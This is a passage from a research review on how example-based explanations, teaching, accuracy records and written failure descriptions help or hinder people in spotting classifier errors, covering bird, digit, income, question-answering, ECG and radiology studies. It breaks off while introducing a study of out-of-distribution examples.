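*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) also found little change in accuracy, in a study where the classifier made fewer errors. People identified wild bees with the help of a classifier that was wrong on two of the ten photographs each person saw. The explanations used traits that an expert had named, such as "fuzzy orange", and selected those whose artificial pictures lay nearest to the bee in the classifier's embedding. The 34 people with explanations averaged 8.24 correct answers, and the 41 without averaged 8.05. Accepting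 every suggestion would have scored 8. People with explanations accepted 24% of the wrong suggestions (16 of 68), compared with 29% (24 of 82) for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Typical examples for non-experts

Comparing five species still requires skill at spotting small differences. Ford and Keane designed a method, feature-guided neighbour selection, to help people who lack that skill. The typical examples it selects made a model's misreadings of Kannada digits look less plausible without making its correct readings look worse.

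The program first finds the regions that matter for each digit. It hides parts of 1,000 training images to see which ones affect the model's answer, keeps the regions that recur, and discards those that make little difference to the model's confidence across the class. It groups the remaining regions by shape and keeps up to seven. It then builds a prototype of the digit by taking the median value of each pixel over all of that digit's training images. Finally, it scores each training image N in the predicted class:

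loss = Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where P is the prototype and Mᵢ is a mask, with 1 for pixels inside region i and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so only differences inside the regions count. The three images with the lowest loss become the explanation.

Suppose an image has three pixels, the only mask covers the first two, and the prototype is (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). A training image of (0.8, 0.2, 1.0) has a loss of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and one of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The program chooses the first image over the second, although the first image's last pixel is far from the prototype's.

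The formula does not include the new digit, so if the program searches the whole class, it will choose the same three images for every digit the model gives that label. This removes the bias of searching for a flattering match, but readers can learn nothing from the pictures about why the model gave this particular digit that label.

Participants in the study judged the model's readings of 36 digits, half of which were wrong. Those shown typical examples judged 70% of the readings correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 65% and 21% for those shown ordinary neighbours. The remaining responses were presumably neutral. Participants shown typical examples also took less time per digit (12.9 seconds instead of 15.7), but they did not find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more.

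Ratings of right answers hardly changed, so participants seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of all answers. This gain would therefore be more likely than that from the five-species display to persist when the system rarely makes errors. But Ford and Keane had no group without examples, so typical examples may only do less harm than the nearest ones.

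The method suits clean, centred digits. Ford and Keane acknowledge that it may work less well on natural images, and the median of 30 birds in different poses would probably be a blur. Typical examples could also cast doubt on a correct answer when the input is unusual. For example, a model might correctly read the paper's illustration of a handwritten four without the usual gap between its top curve and final stroke, but showing three neat fours beside it would make the answer look doubtful.

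People also seem to think of typical members of a class when they explain mistakes themselves. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), cited by Ford and Keane, people altered misclassified images to explain the errors. They often made larger changes than a program that looks for the smallest possible edit, and their edited images were closer to the class's prototypes.

### Criticisms

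The researchers in that study chose their prototypes with MMD-critic, a program that can also select the cases that prototypes represent badly. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) calls these cases criticisms. A person who has seen only adult terns may assume that all terns look like that, and a photograph of a chick would correct the mistake.

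Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, sets out the two steps. To choose a set S of m prototypes from n stored cases, the program looks for the highest value of

J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ),

where i runs over all the stored cases, and j and l run over the prototypes. The function k measures similarity and falls towards 0 as two cases move apart. The first term rewards prototypes for resembling the data, and the second penalises them for resembling one another. The program adds one prototype at a time, always the one that gives the highest J. This brings the prototypes' distribution as close as it can to that of the data, by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (the MMD in the name).

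In the second step, the program calculates for each remaining case

f(x) = average similarity to all stored cases − average similarity to the prototypes.

Criticisms are cases where f is far from zero, whether positive or negative. When the program chooses several criticisms, it adds a bonus for variety so that they don't all show the same oddity.

For example, suppose the data are photographs of eight adult terns and two chicks. Each photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to a photograph of another bird of the same age, and 0 to one of a bird of a different age. With two prototypes, a pair of adults gives J = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and one adult with one chick gives J = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so the program picks two adults. For another adult, f = 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, and for a chick, f = 0.15 − 0 = 0.15, so the first criticism is a chick.

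None of this uses a classifier's answers. A criticism is a case that the prototypes miss, and a classifier may still label it correctly. Criticisms are easy to confuse with classifier errors. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2016), one reviewer described the method as finding examples where a model performs badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo suggest in their slides that a similarity measure taken from the model could make the method useful for evaluating models, but they leave this to future work.

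Their pilot study tested whether people could learn categories from the examples. Four men saw an animal and assigned it to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. Each answered 18 scored questions, divided among four displays:

| Display | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
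| All images, 100 per group | 56% | 1.86 |

Criticisms seem to have helped, but the 12.5-point advantage over prototypes alone amounts to roughly two of the about 18 answers per display. One reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well. Another objected that the paper did not compare the method with existing ways of finding outliers.

A later crowdsourced test supports choosing examples that set groups apart. In *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*, workers classified articles about 7% more accurately with examples chosen by a rule based on the same measure than with examples chosen by any of the alternatives. These workers were also learning categories, so neither experiment shows that such examples help people predict a classifier's mistakes. *SAMOSA* (2025), which presents a method for choosing which cases people should label, suggests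 that atypical cases could help annotators work more accurately but does not test this.

### Inputs unlike the training data

None of these studies tested how people judge a model's answers on out-of-distribution inputs. Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary test photographs of the 200 bird species and later of dog breeds, and Ford and Keane used ordinary Kannada digits. The pilot study of criticisms didn't involve a classifier's errors.

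The five-species display might work much less well for a gull that isn't one of the 200 species. The viewer would have to reject all five birds, but the display could encourage them to pick the closest match instead. People in the bird study rarely had to reject all five, because the right species was usually among them.

The network that compares pairs of birds might help here. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on random pairs of bird photographs, it classified fewer than 1% as the same species. If the network found no match among the likely species, the program could report this to the viewer. But random pairs are easy to tell apart, and the network could still match an unknown gull with a close relative.

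Typical examples would probably make an unfamiliar gull look out of place, but they could do the same for a familiar tern photographed in fog, whether or not the model had labelled it correctly. Criticisms can show an overseer where coverage is thin, such as when the collection has only two chicks, but because they come from the stored data, they can't show a kind of bird that the data lack.

To compare the rules, researchers could retrain the classifier without 20 of the species, then test it on a mix of those species and familiar ones, with some of the familiar birds photographed in unusual conditions. Different groups of people would see nearest, likely-class or typical examples, or none, and judge whether the classifier's labels were correct. Including unusual photographs that the classifier labels correctly would show whether the examples help people notice errors or only make them distrust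 anything strange.

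## Showing people where the model was right and wrong before

The displays compared so far show what stored birds look like, but not whether the classifier labelled them correctly. Developers usually have that information from testing the model. In the think-aloud study of incomes and professions, seeing it helped people reject wrong answers. Other researchers have tried to convey it through lessons, percentages and written warnings.

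### What a record adds to a matching case

A similar training example shows only that some measure places it close to the new input. Viewers still have to judge whether the similarity matters. But if they can see that a bird classifier mislabelled four of the five most similar terns in a test, they have a reason to doubt its answer for the new bird, even if they know nothing about terns.

A model's past errors on similar cases are usually more informative than its past correct answers. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on most kinds of photograph but only 40% of the time on one kind, which makes up a fifth of its work, so its overall accuracy is 80%. If it was wrong on two earlier photographs of the same kind as a new one, the chance that the new photograph is of the weak kind rises from 20% to 90%, and the chance of a right answer falls from 80% to 45%. If it was right on both,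 the chance of a right answer rises only to 88%.

The record of a model's right and wrong answers has to come from cases outside its training data, because models do better on cases they have learned from. The earlier cases also have to resemble the new one in whatever causes the errors. For example, a model's record on terns photographed in sunlight may be little help in predicting its errors on terns photographed in fog.

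### Lessons chosen for the learner

People who learn where a model fails before they start using it can anticipate its errors without seeing its answers. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents a method for choosing which examples to teach them with. The method is based on a mathematical model of the learner, who must decide whether to answer a question or hand it to the AI.

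The learner begins with a prior, which is a rule for when to hand questions over. Each lesson i then adds a case zᵢ, the right decision for it and a threshold γᵢ that sets how far the lesson reaches. For a new case z, the learner consults every lesson whose similarity K(z, zᵢ) is greater than γᵢ. If no lesson is that close, the learner falls back on the prior. Otherwise the lessons vote, weighted by similarity:

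support for a decision = (sum of K for nearby lessons that favour it) / (sum of K for all nearby lessons).

Suppose one lesson taught the learner not to trust the AI on flowers and another to trust it on geography, each with a similarity threshold of 0.5. A question about where a flower grows has a similarity of 0.8 to the first lesson and 0.6 to the second. The first lesson therefore gets 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of the weight, and the learner answers the question without the AI. A question about football has a similarity of 0.2 to both lessons, which is below the threshold, so the learner falls back on their prior. This is close to the exemplar model of human judgement, with a default added for unfamiliar cases.

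The program that picks the lessons needs test cases on which it can compare the AI's expected error with the person's. The person is right to hand a case to the AI when the AI's expected error is no larger than their own. Starting with no lessons, the program tries each case with each possible threshold, adds the pair that would most reduce the team's errors, and repeats. A strict version accepts a pair only if the same decision is right for every test case in the region the pair defines.

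For the strict version, Mozannar and colleagues prove that

errors with the chosen lessons ≤ 0.63 × (errors with the best possible lessons) + 0.37 × (errors with no lessons).

If the learner would make 20 errors without lessons and 5 with the best set, the program's set leaves at most about 10.5. But this bound applies only to the imagined learner. The proof assumes what Mozannar and colleagues call radius consistency, meaning the learner never applies a lesson to a case where the opposite decision is right. The designer also has to know how the learner judges similarity. The researchers suggest using a network's embedding as a substitute, which brings back the risk that the network's measure of similarity differs from the person's.

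The teaching steps are meant to help people learn how far a lesson applies. The learner answers a question, then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. The learner then sees two contrasting cases, one just inside the region and one just outside it, where the opposite decision is right, along with ten words typical of the region. Finally, the learner writes a rule, such as "the AI is bad at questions about flowers," and can reread it later.

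### Who learned the lesson

The researchers tried this with 150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. A program sorted the passages into 11 topics, and the simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 workers got nine lessons chosen by the new method. A second group got lessons chosen by LIME, a method that highlights the words behind a model's answer. Everyone then got 15 new questions, seven of which the AI could answer.

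People who had taken lessons could hand a question to the AI but couldn't see its answer first, so they had to anticipate whether it would be right. The third group had no lessons but did see the AI's answers. The scores measure how far the words of the final answer overlapped with the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Group | All questions | Questions handed to the AI | Questions people answered |
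|---|---|---|---|
| New method, everyone | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| New method, intended lesson learned | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| New method, intended lesson missed | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| LIME lessons | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| No lessons, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Of the 50 people taught by the new method, 25 wrote rules that named the right topics. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of the topic, and 11 wrote rules that made no sense. With LIME, only 14 of 50 learned the intended lessons.

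The people who learned the lesson scored nine points higher than those who missed it, but most of that gap came from questions they answered themselves. People weren't randomly assigned to learn the lesson, so those who did may have been better readers.

The scores for questions handed to the AI are more revealing. Someone who handed questions over at random would get 46.7, the AI's own score (seven out of 15). People who had learned the lesson got 53.4. Given how often they used the AI, this implies that they handed over about 61% of the questions it could answer and 47% of those it couldn't, a d′ of roughly 0.36. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.20 for people who missed the lesson and about 0.56 for people who had no lessons but could see the AI's answers.

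These estimates may understate what people knew about the AI, because someone might keep an easy question even when the AI could answer it. Still, Mozannar and colleagues also noticed that people who had correctly written down where the AI failed often gave it those kinds of questions anyway.

The result may have been weak because the program chose the lessons without knowing anything about these people's skills or priors. In simulations with 30 lessons, learners ended up 6.4 percentage points short of ideal accuracy when the program had that knowledge, and 13.5 points short when it didn't know the learner's skill. With no lessons, they were 16.7 points short.

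It may also be harder to teach people about real models than about this simulated one. Before building the simulated AI, the researchers studied the errors of a leading question-answering model and found only a few small regions where errors clustered. A person can learn that an AI is bad at flowers, but can learn little about errors scattered over every topic.

### Accuracy on similar people

People don't have to remember lessons if they see a number beside each answer. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI that helped them was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, and it was right on 80% of the cases.

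To decide which Californians counted as similar, the researchers trained another decision tree to predict whether the forest's answer would be right. The tree splits people by one detail after another until each person reaches an end point, called a leaf. For each case, the display showed the share of people in the same leaf whom the forest had judged correctly, such as 82.5%. This method groups people by how the forest tends to fail, which suits an overseer better than grouping them by general similarity. But on data balanced between right and wrong answers, the tree's predictions were correct only 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

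| What people saw | Mean score | Correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 | 31.2 |
| AI's answer only | 0.790 | 31.6 |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 0.796 | 31.8 |
| Answer and the AI's confidence | 0.825 | 33.0 |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 0.815 | 32.6 |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. But someone who accepted every AI answer would have got 32 right, and people who saw the AI's record on similar people averaged 0.6 more than that. They averaged one more correct answer out of 40 than people who saw only the AI's answer. Judging by the spread of scores, that one-answer difference is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance.

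The average also hides two opposite effects. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases, and Behzad and colleagues picked those eight deliberately. In four, its confidence and its record on similar people were both below 80%, which was a fair warning. In the other four, both were above 80% and therefore misleading. Compared with seeing the answer alone, the odds that a person followed the AI changed as follows:

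| | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, numbers misleading | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 39% lower | 179% higher | 106% higher |
| Accuracy on similar people shown | 45% lower | 88% higher | 123% higher |

People evidently followed the numbers, whether these supported the AI's answer or counted against it. Across all eight errors combined, neither display clearly changed how often people followed a wrong answer. Scores rose mostly because people trusted the AI more when it was right.

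The experiment could not show much difference between the two displays, because the researchers used only cases where the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both above 80% or both below it. They left out cases where the model is confident but has often failed on similar cases, which is where a record of its past results would be most useful.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which advises physicians, makes a stronger claim. It calls the record on similar cases "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", drawing on a study of 272 participants and five conditions, apparently the same experiment. The 2025 figures don't support this. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the record were more likely to follow the wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. They were less likely to follow it than people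 who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The 2026 paper has stronger support for its finding that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions than for its other main claim, that showing the record on similar cases did. That record helped compared with having no AI, but confidence scores helped at least as much. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, so the experiment doesn't show how physicians would use an accuracy figure with patients.

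### Written descriptions of failure groups

A developer who knows that a model often fails on a certain group of cases can also tell people so directly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings with 225 people, divided among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a warning whenever a case belonged to a known failure group. For birds, the groups were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused.

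The researchers scripted the AI's answers. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one failure group, and 1 of 5 in the other. Its overall accuracy was 73%, but participants were told it was 90%.

On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. On the satellite images they were not, as people were already right about 90% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. The descriptions did help with the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart, but people who saw only the AI's answer tended to accept its mistakes, and adding the description undid that harm.

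On the reviews, the descriptions made no clear difference to accuracy within the failure groups, which were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do with the warning, since few people can recognise a fake review. But there were only two possible answers, so reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both failure groups and accepted them everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30, compared with 22 for accepting every answer.

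Much of the improvement seems to have come from ordinary reviews, where people with descriptions relied on the AI more. They were about 20 points more accurate on these reviews than people working alone, compared with about 13 points for people who saw only the AI's answers. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions made the AI look dependable on ordinary reviews by confining its errors to named groups. The AI was dependable there in this experiment because they had set its accuracy on those reviews to 95%.

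### Finding patterns worth teaching

For language models, someone first has to find the failure groups. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a group is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group.

If a model makes 100 errors on a test, and a group contains 20 of them and 30 right answers, the group's coverage is 20% and its error ratio (wrong answers to right ones) is 0.67. The researchers set the threshold at a ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five groups above the threshold, covering 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, covering 11%, so a person who learned that pattern perfectly would have had no warning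 of the other 89% of its errors.

Automatic methods do not always find these groups. Stringham and colleagues had another model rate how well the generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 to 5. Descriptions from a method that clusters questions by their embeddings scored at most 3.25. When GPT-4o was given all the errors and asked what they had in common, its descriptions scored as high as 4.47, though they did much worse in some tests. The questions that a model fails for a common reason may not have similar embeddings.

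In 2023, Mozannar and other colleagues had already used descriptions from the clustering method to teach people. After the teaching, people worked better with an image model but not with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Stringham and colleagues argue that the 2023 study measured the wrong thing, because a person can know that the model will fail and still not know the answer.

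The researchers repeated the language-model study with 20 people from their own network and asked them only whether they would use the model for a given question. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting the model's failures. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11.

The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. Many people had the same difficulty with the simulated AI, where they misjudged which cases a lesson applied to.

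The lessons may also not explain all of the improvement. Participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, and no control group answered them twice without being taught. Accuracy rose from 0% to 63% even on questions that matched none of the taught patterns, which suggests that people's general willingness to use the model changed.

### From one answer to the next question

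Most people who use a language model get no training and judge what else it can do from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this inference across questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

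For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would produce a change. It distinguished these pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 81%, so people's inferences follow some pattern. It also predicted more frequent changes after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). This makes sense if people expect the model they are judging to be right, because they then learn more from a failure.

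These inferences can make a better model more dangerous. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do arithmetic, one of which can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might use the first model only for arithmetic but trust the second with all of mathematics. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it gives that user more wrong answers because the user also asks it questions it can't answer.

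To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them by

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the chance that people would give it after seeing its answer to another question. BERT supplied the values of b. The weight α sets how much errors count, and the researchers divided the total by its highest possible value. With α = 1, which suits a user who relies on the model when it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best. With α = 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure, it scored worst.

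The reversal in these figures is small. At α = 99, errors dominate the score, so it mostly reflects how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best score, 0.392. People would therefore have given GPT-4 a roughly 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for Alpaca. It may matter more that people would have expected all eight models to succeed on questions they got wrong. These models are long out of date, but a more capable successor could also do well on some questions in ways that lead people to expect too much of it on others.

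*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people generalise as they do because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, an assumption related to belief projection. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success was uncorrelated with how many people failed a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem and gained more when it solved a hard one.

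A longer record did not solve this problem. In another experiment, 117 people each made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its replies like a chatbot, 34% of people ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 15% ended up choosing it for both kinds, and 73% found the best policy. Over ten problems of each kind, using the AI for everything would yield 13.2 successes on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

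Errors that look strange to people had a similar effect outside the laboratory. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot that gave mostly good answers. The mistakes were all equally useless, but some were less like a reasonable answer. Of the people who saw these stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the less strange ones.

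Two other studies suggest the same thing. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were on average closer to humans' choices than to GPT-4o's. Overseers who have seen a model's record will probably still use their expectations about people to predict its behavior in cases the record doesn't cover.

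### Failures that nobody has recorded

Every method in this section depends on failures that someone has already observed. Stringham and colleagues point out that if the test data contain no example of a failure pattern, "it cannot possibly be discovered and taught". More data of the same kind will reduce uncertainty only about familiar cases. A model that makes no mistakes in 30 tests on terns in daylight could still have an error rate of nearly 10% on such photographs, and the tests provide almost no evidence about its error rate on terns at night.

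The methods also differ when a case falls outside the record. In Mozannar's model, the learner returns to the prior, which at least leaves room for caution. The income display has no such fallback and, like nearest neighbours, always shows something. Its tree would put a person from another state, or from a year with much higher wages, into an existing leaf and show a percentage based on Californians in 2018. A novelty detector could warn that the record may not apply.

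Written descriptions carry a further risk, because people may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. That inference was correct in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, where the descriptions covered both of the AI's failure groups. If the AI had also had a third, undiscovered failure group, the extra reliance that helped people on ordinary cases would have led them to accept more of the AI's errors in that group.

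A record also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Cabrera and colleagues recommend rerunning the analysis after each update and giving users new descriptions, since an update can introduce failures that users have no reason to expect. Until someone tests the new version, an overseer who relies on the old record may distrust the model where it has improved and trust it where it has become worse.

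## Studies with professionals and with shifted data

A physician who knows what an abnormal heartbeat looks like may notice a failure that no test has recorded. Most participants in the experiments so far had no such knowledge of terns, dog breeds or Kannada digits, and they mostly judged inputs like those the model had trained on. Other studies address these limitations by recruiting medical staff or by deliberately shifting the data.

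### Heartbeats and their neighbours

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built a display for a network that classifies single heartbeats from electrocardiograms as normal, supraventricular ectopic, ventricular ectopic or fusion beats. The two kinds of ectopic beat are abnormal beats named after the part of the heart where they start, and fusion beats combine a normal beat with a ventricular one. The network represents each beat as 32 numbers, and the display retrieves the 50 training beats whose numbers are closest. A bar chart shows how many of the 50 belong to each class, and a row of dots orders them by closeness. When the user selects dots, the display overlays the traces of those beats.

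The prediction is the most common class among the 50 neighbours. Unlike the five photographs of Caspian terns, these neighbours can come from any class, so some may not belong to the predicted one.

Eleven physicians and three fourth-year medical students tried the display while thinking aloud. Each judged 12 beats with the neighbours and 12 with a comparison display, in random order. The comparison display gave the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the beat that had mattered most to the prediction. In a final round of 12, participants had the neighbours and a tool for editing the beat. Four of the 12 predictions in each round were wrong. Participants accepted these shares of the predictions:

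| Display | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 73% | 64% | −0.25 |
| Neighbours | 48% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Neighbours and editing tool | 50% | 67% | 0.44 |

With highlights, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. With neighbours, they accepted fewer wrong predictions and more right ones, so the gain doesn't come from general suspicion, whereas the gain from boxes on bird photographs seemed to. Judging by the spread between participants, the 25-point fall in false acceptance is about 2.6 standard errors. But nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so part of the gap may exist because highlights made participants' judgments worse. Seven participants using highlights leaned towards the right class and then persuaded themselves that the model's wrong one was correct.

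The network is wrong on 1.7% of ordinary beats. At the rates in the table, participants shown neighbours would question about 9 of the 17 errors in 1,000 beats, along with about 295 correct predictions. They would probably question fewer correct predictions in practice, because nine in ten ordinary beats are normal, whereas the test used equal numbers from the four classes. Participants who withheld agreement often wanted more information about the patient rather than a different diagnosis, which may be a sensible response to a doubtful prediction.

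All 14 participants said they gave a prediction less weight when the neighbours' traces varied a lot. They could sometimes tell why the neighbours differed. In one case the model classified a beat as normal, but a participant saw that the normal neighbours had a P-wave (a small bump before the main spike), while the new beat and the supraventricular neighbours did not. The participant correctly chose the supraventricular class. Eight participants compared neighbours from different classes in this way. A birdwatcher could do the same with terns only if the display included the right species and the birdwatcher knew which features mattered.

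### What editing adds

The editing tool lets a user stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a beat and see how its neighbours change. The user can therefore predict how an edit will change the model's answer and then check. Ten participants used the tool to test such predictions. Others made several small changes to see whether the answer was stable, and one lost confidence in the model after seeing its answer switch quickly from supraventricular to normal.

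Editing did not reduce false acceptance any further, and it could reassure people for a poor reason. One participant thought the model had classified a beat as ventricular because the beat was narrow, so they stretched it and became more confident when the neighbours turned normal. But another participant pointed out that ventricular beats typically have a broad main spike. The test showed that the first participant had understood the model, but it did not show that the model was using a sound medical rule.

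In the 2021 preprint of *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability*, five participants made edits they expected to produce an abnormal class, but the neighbours became more normal, and the participants couldn't explain why. The likely cause was a shortage of abnormal beats in the training data. Only 2.7% of beats were supraventricular and 0.8% were fusion beats, and the network classified about 70% of each type correctly, compared with 99.6% of normal beats.

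Participants relied less on the model after these surprises. But when the neighbours looked wrong, it did not occur to them that the data might contain too few beats of that kind. They understood the problem once the researchers explained it. This gap matters for anticipating failure, because a physician who sees poor neighbours may doubt the prediction for one beat, but has to infer that the model is weak on the whole class to expect the next error. A table showing the number of training beats in each class might have helped participants make that inference.

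### Prototypes that persuade radiologists

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) found a less favourable effect with six radiologists. Their model, Proto-Caps, rates how likely a lung nodule on a CT scan is to be malignant. It scores attributes that radiologists use, such as roundness and margin sharpness, and finds the closest stored prototype for each attribute. It then combines those prototypes to produce the rating.

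The radiologists assessed 36 nodules, half of which the model had rated wrongly. They saw only the model's rating for 12 nodules, the rating and attribute scores for another 12, and the rating, scores and prototypes for the last 12. When the model was right, their accuracy rose with each addition. When it was wrong, the scores made little difference, but adding prototypes lowered their accuracy. Their confidence in the model's wrong ratings tended to rise as the explanation grew.

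An earlier paper on the model, *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), suggested that the prototypes could help detect false classifications. After the user study, the article *Proto-Caps* described the explanations as persuasive and said they tended to lead radiologists to a wrong diagnosis when the model was wrong.

One possible reason is that the prototypes support each attribute separately. If the model correctly identifies a nodule as round with a sharp margin but wrongly classifies it as benign, every prototype will look like a good match. The heartbeat display, by contrast, could show neighbours from both the right and the wrong class.

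The evidence is limited, though. Each display included only six wrong ratings, which gave 36 judgements across the six radiologists. The displays also used different nodules, so harder cases could explain some of the difference. The radiologists saw only one slice of each scan and no patient history, which Gallée and colleagues suggest may have made them less confident and easier to influence.

Specialists reading breast ultrasounds also responded readily to prototypes. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine readers saw six prototypes, drawn from benign and malignant cases, with a score for how much each contributed to the model's answer. For one malignant lesion that the model rated high-risk, seven of the nine either raised their suspicion rating or changed their diagnosis from benign to malignant. These changes were toward the correct diagnosis, but because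 the model was right, the example can't show whether the readers would have resisted a wrong answer.

In 2019 Carrie Cai and colleagues gave pathologists a tool that searched for similar tissue images from past patients and let users refine what counted as similar. The pathologists found the refined results more useful and trusted the algorithm more, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Some also used the controls to work out whether a mistake was their own or the algorithm's. Using the controls this way is closer to oversight than looking at a fixed set of images, but the increase in trust doesn't show that the pathologists would accept fewer wrong answers.

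### Whether expertise prevents false acceptance

The prototypes in the Proto-Caps study seem to have misled the radiologists, even though five of the six assessed lung nodules every day. Studies of wrong advice given without examples suggest this is not unusual. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays missed 2.7% of abnormal cases when working without AI. When an AI system wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented its results. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, their false alarm rate rose from 51% to between 80% and 86%.

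Greater experience within a profession does not clearly help either. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a study of mammograms with heat maps, radiologists made the wrong diagnosis 72% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Their error did not differ significantly with their experience of the task or of AI tools. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, likewise found that neither the diagnostic performance of 28 clinicians nor their trust, as measured by their behaviour, depended on experience. More explanation did not always improve performance or trust.

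In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of those radiographers may have qualified recently, which would make a difference between the groups hard to detect. Most of these studies are small, so they can't rule out a modest benefit from experience.

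Expertise does not reliably prevent false acceptance, but it may still determine what people can do with a suitable display. Spotting a missing P-wave requires medical training, and the medical students in the heartbeat study often said they didn't know enough to decide what to test with the editing tool.

### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

All of these professionals judged cases much like those in the model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, created a shift by leaving certain kinds of case out of the models' training data. Two models predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants in the United States. One used the ICPSR dataset to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and the other used COMPAS to predict whether they would reoffend within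 two years. A third model identified which of five professions a person had from their online biography.

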